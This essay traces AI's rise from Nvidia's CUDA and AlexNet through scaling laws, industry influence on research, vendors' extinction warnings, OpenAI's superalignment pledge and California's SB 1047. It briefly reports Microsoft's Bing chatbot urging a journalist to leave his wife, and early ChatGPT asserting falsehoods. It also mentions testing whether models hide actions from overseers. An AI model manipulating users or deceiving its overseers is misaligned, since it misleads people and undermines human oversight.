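On 8 November 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, a system for writing general programs for its graphics chips (GPUs). Until then, a programmer who wanted a GPU to simulate an antenna had to write the calculation as a drawing task. CUDA let programmers write in a version of C, a common programming language, and spread the work over the 128 processor cores of a new graphics card. In its announcement, Nvidia (2006) promised speeds up to 100 times those of traditional approaches in product design, data analysis, technical computing and game physics. The customers it quoted simulated electromagnetic fields and searched for oil. According to *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (Associated Press, 2006), the company was aiming first at "hardcore gamers", who would pay $449 or $599 for a card. Three months later Nvidia (2007) added bioscience and financial modelling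 to the list of uses.

Nvidia wanted these customers because its main market, PC gaming, was crowded. Entrepreneur reported that Mark Stevens, a board member, later told an interviewer that the company expected to be stuck in that market, "always knocking heads with Intel", unless it developed one nobody else was in. It looked for that new market partly in universities. Nvidia's *2009 Press Releases* (2009) named the University of Tennessee, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as "CUDA Centers of Excellence" and invited applications for research grants of $25,000. More than 300 universities taught CUDA by 2010, and more than 600 did by 2013. Many students therefore learned to program Nvidia's chips before anybody knew which scientific field would need them most.

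### The 2012 image-recognition result

That field turned out to be neural networks. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds up the results. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights in small steps until its outputs improve. Researchers had known the main training method since the 1980s, but large networks took too long to train on ordinary processors.

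In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. They trained their network, later known as AlexNet, on about 1.2 million labelled pictures, which took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards that Nvidia sold to gamers. The correct category was missing from the network's first five guesses for about 15 percent of the test pictures, against 26 percent for the next-best team. Krizhevsky wrote the code in CUDA. The team expected better results simply from faster GPUs and larger collections of pictures, so this promise about Nvidia's future products came from its customers.

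Nvidia's *2013 Annual Review* (2013) opened with a letter in which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described "visual computing" as the company's first priority and celebrated a supercomputer with 18,688 of its GPUs, but did not mention neural networks. Nvidia's *2014 Annual Review* (2014) still presented the company as the leader in visual computing. In February 2015, however, Nvidia told investors that its chips were "helping to ignite the deep learning revolution". Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers. Nvidia's *2015 Annual Review* (2015) quoted Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, as saying that everyone in the business trained on GPUs. A brochure by Nvidia (2016) called the 2012 work the start of the "big bang of modern AI".

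Huang remembers the sequence a little differently. He said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2024) that after AlexNet the company asked what it meant for the future of computers and "drew the right conclusions". Both versions may be true, since a company can plan privately for a market before advertising to it. But in genomics, a machine maker announced a date and the public laboratories then bought its machines to keep up. Here, researchers had chosen the chips before the vendor began promoting them for AI. That later promotion probably brought in investors and more customers, but it cannot explain why Krizhevsky bought two gaming cards.

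### The hardware lottery

"The Hardware Lottery" (Hooker, 2020), an essay by Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named this kind of success. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks had lost this lottery for decades. Hooker contrasts a 2012 Google experiment, which used 16,000 cores of ordinary processors to train a network that learned to recognise cats, with a paper published a year later in which the same task took four GPUs.

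The calculation that suits a GPU is matrix multiplication. Suppose one layer of a network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Each output *yᵢ* is a weighted sum of all the inputs:

*yᵢ* = *wᵢ₁x₁* + *wᵢ₂x₂* + … + *wᵢ,₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀*

The layer needs a million multiplications, but no output depends on another, so 128 cores can work at the same time, each computing about eight outputs. If the programmer feeds in 100 pictures at once, the chip does 100 million multiplications with the same million weights, so it spends little time fetching new numbers from memory.

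Capsule networks, which Hinton and two colleagues at Google presented in 2017, are poorly suited to graphics chips. Hinton was unhappy that ordinary networks could recognise the parts of an object without keeping good track of how the parts fit together. A capsule is a group of units that describes a part's position and orientation as well as its presence. In the 2017 design, each of 1,152 lower capsules predicts what each of ten higher capsules should look like, which takes 11,520 small matrix multiplications instead of one large one. The network then adds up the weighted predictions and adjusts each weight according to how well its prediction agrees with the total. It does this three times, and each round must wait for the previous one to finish. Hooker notes that capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but much worse on GPUs and Google's own AI chips.

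A formula known as Amdahl's law shows what this costs a researcher. If a GPU speeds up a fraction *p* of a program's work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole program runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *s* = 100, a method that can use the GPU for 99 percent of its work runs about 50 times faster, while one that can use it for 80 percent runs less than five times faster. A student working on the second method would wait about ten times as long for each experiment and could try about a tenth as many variations before a deadline, even if the two ideas were equally good.

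Hooker's definition of the hardware lottery is hard to apply because it requires knowing that the losing idea was no worse. Capsule networks, for example, may have lost on their merits. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) argues that the training signal fades in these networks, so many capsules stop learning, and that the networks do not build the hierarchy of parts that motivated their design. Faster chips would not fix either problem. The history of neural networks as a whole is better evidence for the lottery, because their basic method changed little between the 1980s and 2012 while chips changed a great deal. Even there, hardware was only one cause, since the ImageNet dataset did not exist before 2009.

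After 2012 the researchers and the chip makers adapted to each other. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time, but a Transformer processes all the words in parallel during training, which its designers presented as a main advantage. The same year Nvidia put "tensor cores" in its data-centre chips, circuits that only multiply small matrices. The blog Computer Architecture Today describes modern chips as tuned to the commercial uses of neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that developers could keep concentrating on Transformers because the hardware suits them, and neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word.

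*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also steer hardware by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, creating a market that encourages manufacturers to build them. This is sound advice for researchers at a company that orders chips by the thousand, but less useful to a doctoral student. Companies released text diffusion models in 2025, which counts against a complete lock-in, though these models still run on GPUs and consist largely of matrix multiplications.

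### Scaling laws as a promise

By 2020 researchers at OpenAI could put a number on the hope that AlexNet's creators had expressed. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), trained many Transformers of different sizes and measured their loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means a better prediction. With model size and data chosen well, the loss *L* fell smoothly as compute *C* rose:

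*L* = *k* · *C*^(−0.05)

Here *k* is a constant. Because the exponent is small, progress is steady but expensive. If a model starts with a loss of 3.0, the formula gives:

| Compute | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 10× | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| 100× | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 12.0% |

Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. By coincidence, the first version of Moore's law would have produced the same growth in 20 years.

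Kaplan's team advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on a larger model and relatively little on more text. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, found that this was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a separate term for each:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

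In DeepMind's formula for a language model's loss, *N* is the number of weights in the model, *D* is the number of tokens in its training text, and 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large both became. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.99. Its new model, Chinchilla, used roughly the same compute on 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.94. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, later reported that the formula's constants fitted DeepMind's data poorly, but they confirmed the advice to increase model size and training text together.

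Scaling laws became an investment plan, in some ways a more precise one than Moore's Law. OpenAI published GPT-3 four months after Kaplan's paper, with 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. A company could now estimate the result of a very expensive training run before paying for it. Like Moore's forecast, the scaling laws came from people with something to sell and needed correcting soon after others had begun to plan by them. Gopher, for example, was too large for the amount of text it was trained on because its makers followed the uncorrected version.

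Moore's Law came with dates and described components that got cheaper, whereas a scaling law has no date and predicts only what a developer would get by spending more. Each equal improvement costs ten times as much as the last. The scaling law suited chip makers and cloud companies very well, although none of them had written it. It can't explain all of the growth in compute, because developers were scaling up long before they had the formula. OpenAI calculated in 2018 that the compute in the largest training runs had been doubling every three to four months since 2012. The formula gave developers a reason to expect that the next increase would bring gains as well. Only a handful of companies needed that reason, so no industry-wide roadmap was necessary.

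The plan also left out hazards, because loss does not show what a model will be able to do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic pointed this out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Smaller versions of GPT-3 almost always failed to add three-digit numbers correctly. The version with 13 billion weights got 8 percent right, and the full model got 80 percent right. Later critics showed that such jumps often look gradual on tests that give partial credit. That criticism matters less to someone worried about a dangerous skill, since the loss curve does not show when the skill will become reliable. Scaling laws did alarm some of the people who discovered them. Dario Amodei, a senior member of Kaplan's team, left OpenAI with several teammates and founded Anthropic in 2021, with safety as its stated purpose. Since 2024 developers have also improved models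 by letting them reason longer before answering, which Kaplan's formula does not cover.

### Who set the agenda

Companies came to dominate the most expensive research. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson calculated in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that industry built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. Stanford University's annual AI Index, which uses a broader list of notable models, counted 32 from industry and three from universities in 2022, and put industry's share at nearly 90 percent for 2024. The main reason was cost. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken the two gaming cards of 2012 some 3,000 years at top speed. Chesterman and Loy (2026) conclude in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities cannot compete at this frontier and should concentrate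 on judging and checking knowledge.

Most research papers do not involve a frontier model, however, and industry's share of them is much smaller. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Funders were identified from the acknowledgements and classed as industry if they were neither public nor non-profit, a wider group than the giant companies in the title. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 0.6 percent in 1998 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Public and non-profit funders supported about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. These figures understate industry's share, because authors sometimes forget to name funders and gifts of compute or software may never appear. The database also lacked NeurIPS, the conference where Krizhevsky's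 team published in 2012. At NeurIPS in 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers.

Industry-funded papers attracted more citations. The median was 86, against 44 for papers with public or non-profit money and 10 for papers that named no funder. Part of this gap reflects useful tools, since thousands of authors cite PyTorch, the free software from Meta with which they built their networks. Several of the study's more striking claims are weaker than they look:

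- Its headline figure is that 12 percent of industry-funded papers had high impact, against 4 percent of those with other funding. These are each group's h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each) divided by its number of papers. An h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so the ratio favours small groups, and the industry group was by far the smallest.
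- The study states that the type of funding explains 13.3 percent of the variance in citations. The figure comes from a correlation of 0.133, which has to be squared, so the true share is under 2 percent.
- Industry-funded papers did cite one another more than other papers cited them, but only by about two percentage points. Papers in the other two groups favoured their own kind more strongly.
- Industry-funded papers cited slightly newer work, with an average age of 4.8 years against 5.0 for unfunded papers.

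The study is therefore evidence only that company money helped fund about a tenth of these papers and that other researchers gave those papers unusual attention. It does not show that industry research was a closed circle.

Personal ties were much more common than acknowledged grants. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) draws on a survey of computer science professors by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla. A large majority of the professors had at some time taken money from a big technology company or worked for one. The survey covered four leading North American universities, and a past internship is weak evidence of bias, but the result means that academic and company researchers were often the same people at different stages of a career.

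Company money can influence a field without influencing any individual. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this industrial selection. A company picks honest scientists whose work already suits it from a varied pool and does not interfere with their research. The funded scientists publish more, win promotion and train students, so their approach spreads. Nvidia's grants fit this description, since the company did not need to tell anyone what to find if it funded projects that ran on GPUs. Public funding was not always independent either. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 British AI specialists between 2017 and 2019. Many admitted exaggerating slightly to win funds, and some tailored their proposals to the government's technology strategy.

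Defenders of industry's role are right that the field grew and that the approach it chose produced results. Nvidia gave CUDA away, and a graduate student with two gaming cards beat teams that had refined their methods for years. Free software from Google and Meta then let thousands of laboratories train networks that they could not have programmed themselves. The approach worked in translation, speech, protein structure and many other areas, and a funder that had insisted on equal shares for every method in 2012 would have wasted a good deal of money. The defenders' case is less convincing on the variety of research, because cheap tools made it easier for newcomers to do the same kind of work as everybody else. The success of this approach also doesn't show what a different allocation would have produced, including networks whose inner workings people could understand more easily.

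Few of the researchers who joined the field studied its dangers. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, examined 100 highly cited machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019. The papers mostly justified their work by performance, and only 1 percent discussed possible harm. Research on losing control of AI was also rare. Even in 2022, the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe. Conferences rewarded accuracy on shared tests, and there was no equally popular test for danger, though neither Nvidia nor the scaling laws prevented anyone from studying AI's dangers.

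Researchers who criticised the trend towards larger models from inside a company took a risk. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on AI ethics at Google, lost her job after a dispute over a paper on the harms of ever-larger language models, which Google wanted her to withdraw. She said Google had dismissed her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Outsiders had trouble studying the largest models. From June 2020 OpenAI let approved users send text to GPT-3, but they could not examine its weights. In 2022 Meta shared a model of similar size with selected researchers, and a public project called BigScience trained another, BLOOM, and published the weights. The French government paid for the supercomputer time, and the training ran on 384 Nvidia GPUs.

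## Chatbot companies that promised and warned at once, 2022–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by early February 2023 it had 100 million users. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the move to a world with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in almost every field, perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history.

The chatbot companies sold subscriptions while their chief executives signed a warning that AI might cause human extinction. Earlier vendors had not combined selling and warning in this way. The biologists who warned about gene splicing had almost nothing to sell, and Perkin-Elmer's genome announcement listed only risks to the company's own results.

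### How the excitement grew

Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, reconstructed the ChatGPT craze from the web pages of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent people in technology, and 86 *New York Times* articles published between November 2022 and August 2024. He found four themes and presents them roughly in the order they appeared.

The companies first presented chatbots as sources of knowledge. OpenAI's page invited visitors to "Ask me anything", although the first version could not look anything up and often stated falsehoods fluently. Meta's BlenderBot had failed with the same fault a few months earlier. Uncanny stories followed, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, in February 2023 that he was unhappy in his marriage and should leave his wife. Journalists also began to cover the companies as rivals in a race. The *Times* used this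 language more than the executives did, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that the words "race" and "being first" sometimes concerned him. Talk of apocalypse and salvation came last, often from the same people.

This describes the coverage well but explains less convincingly who caused the craze, because Bareis's 17 people include scientists and writers such as Geoffrey Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari alongside the heads of Microsoft and Nvidia. He also defines hype as exaggerated and implausible, so calling a warning hype assumes that it is wrong. He advises ignoring people who hype technology or denying them a platform, which would be harmful if one of them were right about a danger.

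### From one sentence to a summit

The first famous warning of 2023 came from a non-profit organisation, the Future of Life Institute, rather than a vendor. On 22 March it published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but none did. On 16 May Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) mistakenly places the letter six days after this hearing instead of almost eight weeks before it, which makes it look as though a vendor's testimony prompted the warning.

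On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023), more than 350 people signed, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, but Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them for work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta, did not sign.

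The signers gave no probability, date or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could easily sign. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement's purpose was to "open up discussion". The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a comparison of size that the signed sentence does not make.

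Politicians repeated the sentence within months. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament on 13 September. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in a speech in October, before he hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test such models, and several companies voluntarily agreed to let governments examine new models before release.

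Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May and announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement. This order suggests that the executives had some influence on his agenda. It can't show how much, because ChatGPT was already in wide use and Hinton had left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the danger. Legislators could also try the product themselves, unlike the politicians who heard about assemblers in 2003.

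### A compute pledge and a Californian bill

OpenAI made its most concrete promise about safety on 5 July 2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to keep AI that is much smarter than people acting as people intend. The announcement said that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. The company pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over those four years.

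OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured "to date" in July 2023, so the amount was fixed, while the genome project's ethics budget was a share that rose with spending on the technology. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by then, the pledge would have been worth 20 units. If its total later grew to 800 units, those 20 would be 2.5 percent of the total. No law or outside body enforced the pledge, and OpenAI did not publish the number of units.

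The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it and moved its remaining members to other groups. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received the promised share of computing power and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. When five senators asked about the pledge in July, OpenAI replied that it had always covered safety work across the whole company. That version is much easier to meet, because work on chatbots' offensive answers could count along with work on superintelligence. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had met either version.

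In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which gave the companies a chance to support binding rules. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill. The final version would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, over 300 times the compute used for GPT-3. It would have required their developers to publish a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

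Vendors split over the bill:

- OpenAI opposed it, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that Congress should make such rules.
- Google and Meta also opposed it.
- Anthropic asked for changes in July and obtained some of them. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.
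- More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging Newsom to approve it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, which might give the public a false sense of security. Altman had asked for a federal licence rather than a Californian one, so OpenAI's opposition to the bill did not strictly contradict his request. But Congress had passed no such law, and in practice the company opposed the only version of its request that was close to being enacted. A narrower Californian law followed in 2025, requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

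### Marketing

Many critics concluded that the warnings were advertising. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To say that a product's successors could destroy humanity is to say that the company knows how to build something extraordinarily powerful.
2. Investors and governments want power, and the danger lies far enough ahead that it does not put off anybody buying the present version.
3. A warning therefore brings a vendor attention and money at little cost.
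4. That benefit is the reason vendors give such warnings.

The best-known word for this suspicion predates ChatGPT. In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a vendor's boasts about how powerful its technology is but presents that power as terrible instead of wonderful. He was criticizing academics and journalists. Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which featured Vinsel, extended the idea to the vendors themselves.

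Some evidence suggests that frightening stories spread easily. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) follows one forecast about jobs. In 2013, two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Headlines turned this into a prediction that half of all jobs would disappear by 2034. A 2014 survey in which many experts expected new jobs to balance the losses got almost no coverage. A later OECD report put the share of American jobs at risk at 9 percent. Audétat argues that storytellers compete for readers' fixed amount of attention. After decades of promised cures and endless energy, he says, readers no longer believed optimistic forecasts, so pessimistic ones did better. He thinks venture capitalists were happy to switch to pessimistic forecasts.

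Audétat's case does not establish the last step. The 47 percent forecast had a precise, startling number and the 2014 survey did not, so the number may explain the difference better than the gloom does. He also reports that the excitement faded in March 2018, after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian and the Cambridge Analytica scandal revealed the misuse of Facebook data in politics. If fear alone helped to sell AI, those events should not have dampened the excitement. Demonstrated harm seems to affect an industry differently from imagined harm.

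The marketing argument is weakest where it infers companies' motives for issuing warnings from the benefits they gained. Companies in most industries play down the worst things their products might do, because such admissions attract regulators and lawsuits. AI vendors also did not need warnings to make money. In 2023, Nvidia's shares more than tripled while its chief executive promised prosperity, and Meta's nearly tripled while its chief AI scientist mocked talk of extinction. The argument does explain well why warnings focused more on future models than on those for sale, and why OpenAI could praise regulation in general while resisting a particular bill.

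### Authority over the future

A company may want its warnings to bring it authority over AI, which lasts longer than sales. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) argues that leading developers' public visions help establish them as the people entitled to decide what happens with AI. He compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, about 1,000 words long, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about 10,000. In October 2024 Amodei predicted that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

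Barkett starts from the idea that whoever defines a technology's future also limits which choices seem open. He identifies four habits shared by the essays. Each writer distances himself from prophets and propagandists, then makes vast predictions anyway. Each describes the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people at most intellectual work, as the next step in history instead of the result of particular investments. Each admits risks without changing his forecast. And each describes a future that nobody could reach without companies like his own, while hardly mentioning that they are businesses. Because two rivals with different attitudes to risk wrote this way, Barkett concludes that their position produced the pattern, not just their personalities.

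Barkett thinks the essays help to create a new role, the steward of humanity's technological future, and cast the company in it. He accepts that they are also what an economist might call ordinary signalling, in which confident talk supports a share price and humane talk soothes regulators. The difference matters for policy because rules on disclosure might correct misleading signals, but a legislature that has accepted a company as steward will ask it what the rules should be.

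There are good reasons to doubt the claim about position. Amodei worked at OpenAI until the end of 2020, so the two authors came from the same small circle and may have learned the same way of talking there. Barkett examines only two essays, both mainly about benefits, and doesn't compare them with anything from a firm in a different position. He also offers no evidence about how readers reacted, and he dismisses Amodei's caution too quickly. Amodei lists physical limits, clinical trials and human institutions as reasons why progress will take years instead of days, which narrows his prediction.

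Some events of 2023 fit the view that the warnings gave companies authority better than the view that they were marketing. The heads of three companies met a prime minister, who then held a summit on the danger they had described, and governments relied on those companies to volunteer their models for testing. Altman's proposed licence would have strengthened the firms best able to afford compliance. Such influence would not show that the executives were lying about the danger.

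### Sincerity

Some of the people who warned had little or nothing to gain. Bengio was a university professor, and Hinton gave up a job at Google. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. The simplest explanation of the warnings is that many experts believed them.

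Hinton's sincerity does not prove Altman's, and people can sincerely believe what suits them. Donald MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which managers are surer of a technology than the people who test it, is one reason to trust a frightened scientist more than a confident executive. The clearest sign of sincerity would be giving something up, and the evidence of that differs by person and company. Leike resigned, and the employees who backed SB 1047 asked for limits on their own employers. Anthropic accepted some constraint, while OpenAI let its compute pledge become vague and opposed the bill. None of the three readings fits all of these people, and an executive can fear a technology, profit from it and want to control it at the same time.

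In *Big bang, low bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that motives should matter less than this debate supposes. He defends the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He roughly estimates one serious accident for every ten million commercial flights and suggests that rate as an upper limit for acceptable risk to the whole species. The surveyed researchers' 5 percent is 500,000 times higher. This ratio is only a rough guide, because one figure covers a single flight and the other covers the whole development of a technology, but it explains why Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss the risk. He warns that attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm are usually noise, unless they bear on the credibility of the advice.

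An obvious objection is that such a rule lets anybody demand attention by naming a big enough catastrophe. Price replies that the rule should apply to warnings from people with relevant expertise, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Others doubt that expertise. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, selected from 233 search results, and found many speculative claims, including definitions of dangerous AI that depend on machine consciousness. This is a fair criticism of those papers, but it has limited force against Hinton or Bengio, because the search left out preprints and company reports, where much technical work on AI safety appears. Bareis and his colleagues also say that politicians' ties with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policy. This reverses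 Andreessen's position, since his 2023 manifesto called slowing AI down a form of murder.

### Deep hype and forecasts with dates

Belsunces Gonçalves offers a theory of why AI promises might never be tested. Ordinary hype is about a product that soon succeeds or disappoints, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which he says makes it "nearly impossible to verify in the present". AGI has no agreed definition, its proponents keep changing the date, and nobody can say exactly what it will do or earn. Promoters can therefore present it as both imminent and distant, which lets them justify urgent investment without having to deliver. He argues that talk of extinction serves the same purpose because it makes the imagined machine seem more real and its builders more responsible.

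The theory works for phrases like OpenAI's aim to benefit "all of humanity", which no test could refute. But Belsunces Gonçalves also collects forecasts that carry dates or describe particular abilities, and by December 2026 people could check several of them:

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shane Legg of DeepMind, 2011: a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028 | Still open |
| Sam Altman, September 2024: superintelligence perhaps in "a few thousand days" | Cannot fail before about 2030 |
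| Dario Amodei, October 2024: "powerful AI" as early as 2026, able among other things to prove unsolved theorems | Met for theorems, not for the whole definition |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may soon join the workforce | Met in software |

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the company published the proof with a computer-checked version. Agents were also doing much of the ordinary programming. Decrypt reported that month that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, though a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

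Bareis describes how scientists accused von der Leyen of hype for saying in May 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning the following year. In mathematics, at least, the results above support her forecast more than their objection. Belsunces Gonçalves repeats reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to declare that they had reached AGI once it had earned at least $100 billion in profit. This much-mocked definition is an odd measure of intelligence, but an accountant could confirm whether it had been met.

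Legg's forecast of a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028 is hard to check, because it will look reasonable whether or not AGI arrives by then. He would have to make many such forecasts before anyone could see whether about half of them came true. Warnings of extinction are even harder to check, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one, and a warning that worked would prevent the event it predicted. "Deep hype" therefore describes the warnings better than the promises. But people can test smaller steps towards a catastrophe, such as whether a model helps a novice make a weapon or hides its actions from its overseers.

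### Whether talk of extinction hides present harm

In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. They argued that talk of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. This distraction claim descends from Alfred Nordmann's complaint that speculative ethics about nanotechnology used up concern that present technologies needed. Its supporters add that stories of extinction are more gripping than stories of biased hiring software, and so draw attention away from the victims of existing systems. Bareis, for example, holds that the 2023 letters pushed aside questions about misinformation and about a few companies owning the models and data.

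Vinsel also blames the critics. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his 2024 complaint that academics who denounce technology's injustices often then study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet, instead of systems that are already hurting people. If he is right, some of the distraction comes from scholars' choice of subjects. Price argues instead that regulators have to deal with near and distant risks together, and that the quarrel between the two camps has been the real distraction.

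Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on the public in three online experiments in 2024, registering their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 10,800 people through the survey company Prolific, and no one took part twice. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening lines, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its present harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were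 within ten years, and how much they would matter.

People who had read about extinction did rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction claim were right, they should also have rated present harms lower than people who had read nothing. The differences were:

| Rating of present harms | First experiment to ask | Repeat in June 2024 |
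|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the February increase of 0.18 was clearly significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, so chance alone would produce three or four false positives at the usual 5 percent threshold. The one result in favour of distraction, the fall of 0.42 in May, just missed the threshold after correction and did not recur in June. Judging by the published figures, the June experiment could rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points. In all groups, participants worried more about present harms than about extinction. They rated the impact of both about equally but considered extinction much less likely.

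Their title is slightly stronger than their conclusion that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Reading five headlines once is also little exposure compared with two years of news, and the researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

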